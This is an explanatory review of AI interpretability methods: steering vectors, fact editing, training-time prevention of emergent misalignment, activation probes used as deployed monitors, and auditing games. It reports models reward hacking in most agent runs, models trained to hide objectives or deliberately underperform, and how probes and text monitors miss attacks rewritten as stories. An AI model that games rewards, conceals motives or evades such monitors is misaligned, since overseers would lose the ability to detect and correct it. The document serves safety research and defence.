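*v* = (mean *h* over flattering examples) − (mean *h* over frank examples)

They often rescale *v* to a length of 1, which gives *w*, so that a separate number *α* sets the strength. While the model writes, they replace each activation at that layer with

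*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

A positive *α* should make the answers more flattering and a negative one less so. Later layers use the changed activations. The parameters stay the same, so engineers can adjust the vector's strength or switch it off at any time.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Say the flattering examples produce (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6), and the frank ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). Then

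*v* = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

This has a length of 5, so *w* = (0.6, 0.8). If a new activation is (2, 1), steering with *α* = 5 gives

(2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

which is close to the flattering average. Steering with *α* = −5 gives (−1, −3), further from flattery than either frank example. With *α* = 25 the result is (17, 21), far outside anything the examples produced, and the later layers may turn it into nonsense. A push strong enough to change the behaviour can therefore also damage the writing.

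Researchers can also remove a direction altogether by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

For (2, 1), *h* · *w* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *w*. Neither operation requires knowing how the model uses the direction. Researchers often choose the layer by trying several and keeping the one where steering works best.

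### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *AxBench* on two open models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. Potts, who defends interpretability research, was a co-author. The team took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and tried to make the models work each one into their answers to ordinary instructions. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

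A language model then judged each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, answering the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer marked 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in the middle of gibberish therefore scores zero. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

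| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
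| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models clearly better than the other methods did. It scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means scored about 0.24 on both. LoReFT, which came second, also changes activations, but it learns how to change them from examples of the desired answers.

The two columns also rank the methods differently. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick better SAE features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for steering the model.

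AxBench somewhat favours prompting. Many of its concepts are particular words or topics, and developers train these models to follow instructions, so asking for a topic usually works. Prompting may fail on some safety problems, such as when a model detects that it is being tested and continues to act accordingly even after being told that it isn't. But developers have little reason to steer a model when a one-sentence prompt produces the behaviour they want.

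### Whether better steering closes the gap

SAEs can steer models better than AxBench suggested. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange forum posts and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as the LoRA baseline. The comparison is loose, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts and the SAE scores came from concepts the new procedure selected. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than in production.

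A stronger challenge to prompting came from studying what a prompt does to activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a small gate that reads each activation and decides how hard to push:

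*h*′ = *h* + *α* · max(0, *h* · *u* + *b*) · *w*

Training sets *u*, *b* and *w* so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. This method, called A-PSR, beat prompting on part of AxBench when applied at every layer, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger one. But the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three traits more relevant to safety: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. They adjusted each method until its answers were as coherent as prompted ones, then measured how strongly the answers showed the trait. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a plain difference in means at one layer scored 28.9, prompting scored 91.5 and A-PSR scored 92.5. A-PSR also beat prompting on the other two models tested.

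Prompting still did better at some tasks. When the larger Gemma model had to follow formatting instructions, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Using both together raised the rate to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, a gain a developer could use. On some other models, the combination made the text less coherent.

The case for replacing prompts with steering weakened again in October 2026. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and counted many more side effects, including losses in mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and safety. Every steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger combined side effect. For example, in one set of tests on the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and lowered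 relevance by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

The methods also differed in how well they carried over to other languages. Yang and colleagues built the interventions with English data and then tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. Prompting kept all of its overall improvement and A-PSR kept 92%, but difference in means kept only 46%. The fluency loss from difference in means also more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58 points, so a company that tested it only in English would have missed much of the damage.

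Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering because engineers can increase its strength gradually and produce effects that a prompt doesn't. They also found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. The evidence supports adding carefully tuned steering to a prompt more than replacing the prompt with it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Engineers can also edit a model's parameters. It would seem sensible to edit the layer that stores a false or dangerous piece of information, and a technique called causal tracing appeared to locate such layers. Given a prompt like "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may assign 92% probability to "Seattle". Researchers add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the probability falls to almost zero. They then copy the original activations back in, a few layers at a time, to see which layers restore the answer.

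Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact inside a model helps with editing it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to replace each with a false one by editing different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding each fact's tracing results, which estimate where the model stores it, raised this to only 94.8%.

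In that comparison, tracing had little variation in success to explain, because edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what several others contribute, so the best place to edit isn't necessarily where the model stores the fact. Tracing had still helped researchers work out which word in a sentence to target.

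Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem came from what causal tracing measures. They drew on earlier work that divides the recall of a fact into stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, some layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the activations. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the answer, so it tends to pick out the extraction stage. An edit there can leave the original sport in the activations, where a differently worded question might still retrieve it.

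Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training probes to predict the sport and noting where their accuracy rose quickly. They then retrained only those layers to give each chosen athlete a different sport, and compared the result with edits guided by causal tracing and with retraining the whole model. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested the edits in several ways:

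- The original edits used a sentence to complete. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer far more often, by a margin of over 40%.
- They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
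- Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers after edits guided by tracing. Edits to the lookup layers left the least trace of it.

This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can improve control, because editing in the wrong place gave worse results with the same amount of retraining. It also confirms Hase and colleagues' doubts about tracing, which often did no better than retraining the whole model. The advantage was smaller in other tests, such as changing the sport of every basketball player at once, where most methods performed about equally well. An athlete's sport is also much simpler to remove than a dangerous skill, which may draw on many facts and procedures. Orgad and colleagues call such surgical fixes promising but "not yet fully practical".

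### Changing activations during training

Developers can try to stop a model from learning something unwanted, rather than correct the finished model. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned on one narrow task spreads to others.

Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control such changes. A language model takes a description of a trait, such as "evil", and writes questions and two sets of instructions, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes a preventative use in which developers add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning, so the model can fit the data without shifting its parameters towards the trait. They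 remove the vector before deployment, which ideally removes the trait too.

Casademunt and Juang's method, concept ablation, instead removes the unwanted directions during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers found a small group of directions associated with a bad persona and removed them at every step of a fine-tune that would normally cause broad misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when they removed the same number of random directions.

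The bad persona's directions overlapped with those for the model's usual assistant character, so removing them might have worked only by weakening the assistant. The researchers repeated the experiment with the overlap removed. The misalignment rate was still 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for a model trained without the intervention. Adding the same directions to an untouched model made it misaligned, which is further evidence that they caused the behaviour.

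*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a related method across six kinds of training data. It identified a few internal features that controlled the misaligned behaviour, then discouraged the model from strengthening them. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, with no loss of general quality or of performance on the task the model was learning. But the misalignment returned when training continued for long enough, apparently through other features or layers. If so, researchers who block one route to a behaviour also need to watch for others.

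Steering a model after it has become misaligned looks less effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Two versions of steering towards honesty lowered that rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. They also raised honesty from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, above the original model's 56.3%. Misalignment may have fallen only partway because the steering targeted honesty rather than misalignment as a whole.

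### The prompt that does a similar job

Developers can address the same problem with text alone. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general trait. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow task. A second 2025 paper with the same main title presents the method as a simpler alternative to steering during training, because it requires changing only the prompts.

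Inoculation prompting is a serious rival to persona vectors and concept ablation. To pass the added-value test, those two methods would need to prevent misalignment more reliably than the prompt, or do less harm to what the model is supposed to learn. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares all three approaches with its own method across nine training set-ups, measuring how much of the unwanted trait remains and how well the model learns the wanted one. For emergent misalignment, the steering vectors were built from the inoculation prompts, so both methods used the same description of the trait.

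*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained with inoculation prompting could behave well on standard tests but badly when the prompt contained cues that resembled the harmful training data. The same happened when researchers mixed in harmless data or added corrective training afterwards. These measures still often removed the misalignment that appeared without cues and made it less frequent when cues were present.

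The finding also affects how far to trust the 0.0% result after removing the persona directions. A model can score zero on a standard test and still misbehave when given the right cue. A fair comparison between prompts and changes to activations would test both with such cues.

### Defences against deliberate attack

AxBench uses ordinary instructions, so it doesn't test whether steering withstands hostile users better than prompting does. Steering might, because a hostile user can write text that overrides a developer's prompt but cannot directly switch off a vector that the developer adds to the activations. But Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which steering changed how easily people could jailbreak a model, so a vector added for one purpose may weaken another safeguard.

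There is also a reason to think that defences should work on internals. Guo and colleagues cite research on models trained to avoid toxic language, in which the representations of toxicity remained after the training and were just not triggered. A jailbreak may succeed by triggering them again. Researchers have tried to prevent this in several ways:

- **Representation engineering**, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, can suppress patterns of activity linked to harm or dishonesty.
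- **Circuit breakers** train the model so that activations leading towards a harmful answer get diverted before the model can complete it.
- **Latent adversarial training** disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. Developers hope this will protect it against failures that nobody has thought to include in the training prompts.

Some of the field's best-known critics helped develop these defences. Hendrycks co-authored the original papers on representation engineering and circuit breakers, and Casper led work on latent adversarial training. Hendrycks and Hiscott credit representation engineering with making models more honest, making them more robust to attack, and helping them unlearn knowledge people could misuse. Orgad and colleagues credit latent adversarial training with removing backdoors and improving robustness.

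Neither account compares these gains numerically with those from ordinary safety training, so they give reason to take the defences seriously but don't show how much safer a company would be if it adopted them. AxBench mentions circuit breakers and latent adversarial training as ways to increase robustness but doesn't test either. A convincing comparison would give both kinds of training the same budget, let attackers adapt to each, and count how many harmless requests each model wrongly refused.

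### How much understanding these methods needed

Most of the successful methods, including persona vectors, LoReFT and latent adversarial training, required access to activations and examples of the behaviour, but no explanation of how the model produces it. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that safety can progress without mechanistic understanding, by measuring and changing representations directly.

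Some results did depend on learning more about the model. Heyman and Vandeputte improved steering after they saw that a prompt's effect varies from token to token, although they then used training to set the details. *BLOCK-EM* had to identify which features controlled the misalignment before blocking them. Guo and colleagues relied most on mechanistic understanding, because they needed to know that a model looks up a fact before it extracts the answer. None of these projects required anything close to a complete account of the network.

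Evidence of use in real products currently favours the simpler approach. According to *Conditional misalignment*, developers have used inoculation prompting in the later stages of training frontier models. AxBench, the later steering comparisons and the editing studies all used open models in research settings. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness to test the model. Companies have reason to be cautious about steering a model while it serves customers, because the steering vector can affect every answer, including the great majority that were already fine, while a monitor that only reads activations leaves those answers unchanged.

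## Do monitors that read activations improve deployed systems?

By late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using probes to monitor models in use. Google and Anthropic have published detailed comparisons of their probes with monitors that read only text. These comparisons show fairly directly whether access to a model's internals helps in practice.

### How a probe watches a running model

A monitoring probe turns the model's activations at each token into a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took theirs from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined together the activations from every layer of Claude, which worked better than using fewer layers. If *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j*, the simplest probe computes

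*s*ⱼ = *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*

where a higher score means that harm is more likely. Engineers fit *w* and *b* to conversations already labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the model itself.

The labels describe whole conversations, but the probe scores single tokens, so engineers need a rule for combining scores. Averaging works badly when the harm is a small part of a long text. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and 20 of them in a row contain a harmful request. If those 20 score 5 each and the other 980 score −1, the average is

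(20 × 5 − 980 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = −0.88

With an alarm threshold of zero, the prompt passes. But a rule that averages each run of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average gives 5, which sets off the alarm.

Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because each extra harmless token is another chance to cross the threshold. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing it, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off the alarm about 1% of the time. A harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would cross the threshold nine times on average.

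Anthropic's probe also has to score an answer before the model has finished writing it. Two conversations may start with the same harmless words, but only one may later become harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd token would not cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

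Cunningham and colleagues estimate how little a probe adds once the model has computed its activations. For a probe that reads all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, the cost is

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations to process the same token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

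### Why one monitor is not enough

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Take one million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and a probe that detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

harmless conversations flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 10,100 flags are correct. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would block about 10,000 harmless ones to stop 90 harmful ones.

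A second check that uses more compute can sort through the flags. If it also detects 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless conversations remain. Now 45% of the flags are correct, and the second check runs on only 1% of the traffic. However, the system misses 19 harmful conversations instead of 10. Engineers can catch some of these by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm from the probe only triggers the second check.

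Google and Anthropic both tested such arrangements, known as cascades. OpenAI has one for detecting misbehaviour by its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists its layers, starting with activation probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

### What Google found on long and unfamiliar prompts

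Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because defenders ask similar questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. As a baseline, they had other Gemini models classify the same prompts.

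| Test | Probe that averages all tokens | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
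| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The long prompts were mostly computer code, often more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or inside it. The averaging probe missed nearly all of these attacks. The chosen probe combines the scores in each run of 10 tokens, weighting some tokens more than others, and keeps the highest result. It missed only 3.03% of the attacks, although it was trained without any long prompts. Another design caught every long attack but also wrongly flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked well but was 22 times as expensive.

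The chosen probe was much weaker on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing more than two in five. The text monitor missed a fifth of them, so it isn't secure either. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

The paper's results suggest that the best probes were comparable to the best text monitors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper says in places that probes outperformed the language models, but its combined error measure, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, doesn't support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04% on that measure, the chosen probe scored 2.64%, and no probe beat Flash. The uncertainty is too wide to conclude that Flash was better.

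The researchers then built a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

Drawing on this research, Google has since added probes to public versions of Gemini to detect cyberattack misuse. The error rates above come from test sets, and real users may write prompts unlike any in those sets.

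### What Anthropic found on real traffic

Anthropic's evidence is closer to actual use. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to block jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first built a cascade in which a small language model screened everything and a larger one checked what the first flagged. They then replaced the small model with a probe and averaged its score with the larger model's to make the final decision.

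| | Cascade of two text classifiers | Cascade with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, as a share of Anthropic's older system | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | 8.78 | 5.05 |
| Real traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |

This comes close to the with-and-without comparison that the added-value test asks for. The probe cut the cost by a factor of about eight, and the reason is easy to reconstruct. In the first cascade, the small model accounted for about 77% of the cost because it had to read every conversation. Replacing it with a nearly free probe leaves 23%. The share of traffic sent to the second stage also fell from about 10% to 5.5%, so the remaining cost is roughly

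23% × (5.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 13%

or about one-eighth of the original.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Paid attackers found five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts on the first cascade and one in 198,000 on the second. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none about 48% of the time, so the difference could be chance. The two systems also protected different Claude models. Still, it is encouraging that more than 1,700 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

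The probe did not reduce refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the probe cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for an earlier system, but the cascade without a probe had already reached 0.036%. The probe cascade refused about 140 more requests per million than the one without, and the refusal rate doesn't show how many of those requests came from users who meant harm.

The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system scores conversations without acting on the scores. Nobody knows how many of those conversations were harmful, so the detection rate can't be calculated from them. To measure detection, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, and the probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. They cut these records off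 at 20,000 tokens, far short of the lengths at which Google's simpler probes failed.

### Whether the probe catches what a text monitor misses

Saving money is one benefit. A safety team also wants to know whether a probe catches anything new. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of harmful conversations and a probe misses 30%, and the company acts when either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss the same conversation

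0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

of the time. If the probe misses everything that the text monitor misses, adding it achieves nothing and the system still misses 20%. The probe's own miss rate is the same in both cases, so that number can't tell a company whether to buy it.

If one monitor catches 80% of harmful conversations, the other catches 70%, and their errors are independent, a strict cascade, which acts only when both monitors flag a conversation, catches 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. This is why the first stage needs a low threshold, and why Anthropic averages the two scores instead of letting the second stage overrule the first.

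Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded jailbreaks, their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three monitors were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. They chose each pair's weights using the same data they tested it on, which inflates every pair's results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the pair that included the probe. The true figure for a system like the one in the example is therefore probably between 6% and 20%.

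Google's results are similar. Its chosen probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but more attacks disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues also cite a study in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher.

A newer black-box method competes more closely with probes than earlier ones did. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude judge the safety of a conversation after each of its replies. Like a probe, this adds little computation, largely because the model has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results. It needs to read only a short instruction and write a few more tokens. At a false alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the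 high-priority ones.

Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier and cover many kinds of harm, so they aren't comparable with the results for weapons or cyberattacks. Self-assessment has a clear advantage over probes because it improves whenever the model does. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so engineers must train a new one for the next model. Self-assessment also gives a reason for each flag. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

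A probe can flag a problem while the model is still writing, whereas self-assessment can only run once a reply is complete. A prompt that gets a model to help with an attack might also get it to classify the conversation as safe. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer of defence, which is sensible if the errors of self-assessment differ from those of the other layers. A direct test would measure how much adding a probe improves a system that already has self-assessment.

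### Probes for deception, invented facts and cheating

The monitors described so far look for dangerous users. Other probes look for misbehaviour by the model itself, which is harder to detect reliably from text. Kramár and colleagues cite 2025 research by Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors as showing that probes can detect a model's hidden intent to deceive. They add that such probes often work earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers.

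Engineers can collect thousands of real requests for help with hacking to train a probe, but they have few confirmed cases of a model deceiving people without being instructed or trained to. If they create examples by instructing or training a model to lie, the probe may learn to recognise that set-up instead of deception in general. Segerie raised this doubt about the probes that detected planted bad behaviour in models.

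Invented facts, often called hallucinations, are easier to label because people can check them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes signs that models represent whether they know any facts about a person. A probe might be able to use this signal to warn that a biography is probably invented before the model has finished writing it. The probe would be less likely to help when a model has learned a false claim from its training data, because the model may not represent the claim as doubtful. A deception probe should not flag the claim either, because the model is not lying.

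Reward hacking, or cheating on tasks, provides many real examples of misbehavior. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire tested three leading open models on three agent benchmarks and found cheating in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers wrote simple code examples with and without cheating, and used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a direction. They also looked for ordinary web text that strongly activated this direction. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another a program that hid information it would need later. These passages suggest that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not a quirk of the code examples.

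According to Goodfire, probes of this kind catch cheating that monitors of written reasoning miss, and they generalise well beyond their training data. This is better evidence about spontaneous misbehaviour than a test with planted flaws, because nobody told these models to cheat. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also counts a wide range of behaviour as reward hacking, including copying a remembered solution when the model was told to solve the problem itself.

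False alarms matter much less when the behaviour is this common. If 500 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms produces 450 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so about 99% of its flags are correct. In the earlier example with one million conversations, less than 1% of the same monitor's flags were correct. Probes may therefore be easier to use during training, where cheating is frequent, than for catching rare sabotage after release.

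In laboratory settings, models optimised against a probe can defeat it. Amodei advises keeping interpretability scans out of training so that they remain a reliable check, and this applies to probes too. Goodfire proposes uses consistent with this advice, such as pausing a training run when the probe detects cheating, or finding the impossible tasks that encourage cheating and fixing them before training continues.

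### Monitors that produce text

Every probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, do not. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2026, it considered them too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training. At 200 tokens of text per activation, a full reading of a 10,000-token conversation would require

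200 × 10,000 = 2 million tokens

By December, according to Lindsey, tools for translating internal activity into text were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reading only selected moments would reduce the compute such a monitor needs. If a probe picked out 50 suspicious tokens in that conversation, the reading would take 10,000 tokens instead of two million.

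Another obstacle is that NLAs invent details. A researcher studying one incident can check these details by other means, but a monitor that reads millions of conversations, almost all harmless, could raise many false alarms even if it rarely invented anything alarming. Anthropic has published detection and false alarm rates for its probes, and no one can compare the probes with text-producing monitors until those monitors have published rates too.

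### Whether ordinary classifiers deserve the credit

Critics of mechanistic interpretability can accept all the results for probes and still give the field no credit. They can argue that a probe used only as a classifier is ordinary machine learning, the same objection Marks raised about SAEs. Barez and colleagues likewise list probing separately from mechanistic methods.

The details of the two production papers support the critics. Google's and Anthropic's researchers improved their probes by changing how scores combine across tokens, which layers the probe reads and how training weights its errors, without needing to know how Gemini or Claude recognises a dangerous request. Google automated part of the work with AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Its search of about 2,500 designs produced some of the same ideas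 the researchers had.

Five of the eight researchers who signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also worked on the Gemini probes. Interpretability researchers therefore did produce something that a company deployed, but they did so as part of the strategy they adopted after giving up on complete reverse engineering. Their success mainly supports that strategy rather than the older one.

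The reply is weaker as an argument for using only black-box methods. Anthropic's probe cascade was much cheaper to run than its cascade of text classifiers, and the text classifiers' errors were more similar to each other than to the probe's. A safety team that ignored activations because probes are not "really" interpretability would spend more on a defence that is probably no stronger.

Interpretability in the stricter sense has so far mainly helped researchers check what a probe has learned. For example, Goodfire searched for text that activates its cheating direction. The question-mark feature described earlier also exposed a flaw in DeepMind's data on harmful intent. A probe trained on the uncorrected data could have treated any question as harmless, and so missed harmful requests phrased as questions.

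## Does interpretability find problems that behavioural testing misses?

The probes in the production systems are designed to detect known dangers, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Before release, developers also audit a model for flaws that nobody has thought of. In a real audit, nobody knows which flaws the model has, so it is hard to tell which tools helped. In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in the model, so they can check which tools help auditors find it.

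### A model trained to please its grader

Marks and co-authors at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a program that grades answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused this version of Claude, describe its training. The original researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

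To win, a team had to discover the model's motive, not just a symptom such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Three of the four teams succeeded. They could examine both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team could only converse with the model. Because the fourth team lacked both kinds of access, we can't tell from this result which kind mattered.

A follow-up by Bricken and co-authors separated the two. They replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave them sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on text that left them out. The SAE may therefore have mainly been an elaborate way to search the training data, which developers can do without one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search only the first-stage training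 data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

Some planted flaws are harder to find without access to a model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a game run by Taylor and co-authors, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

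A test with a single planted motive might favour one tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stricter one for others.

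An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool. In every run it could chat with the model, and it made ten guesses at the end.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
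| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. Text completion has the model continue a passage outside the usual chat format, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. Both can bring out things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. They helped only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent wrote its own, it did no better than with chat alone.

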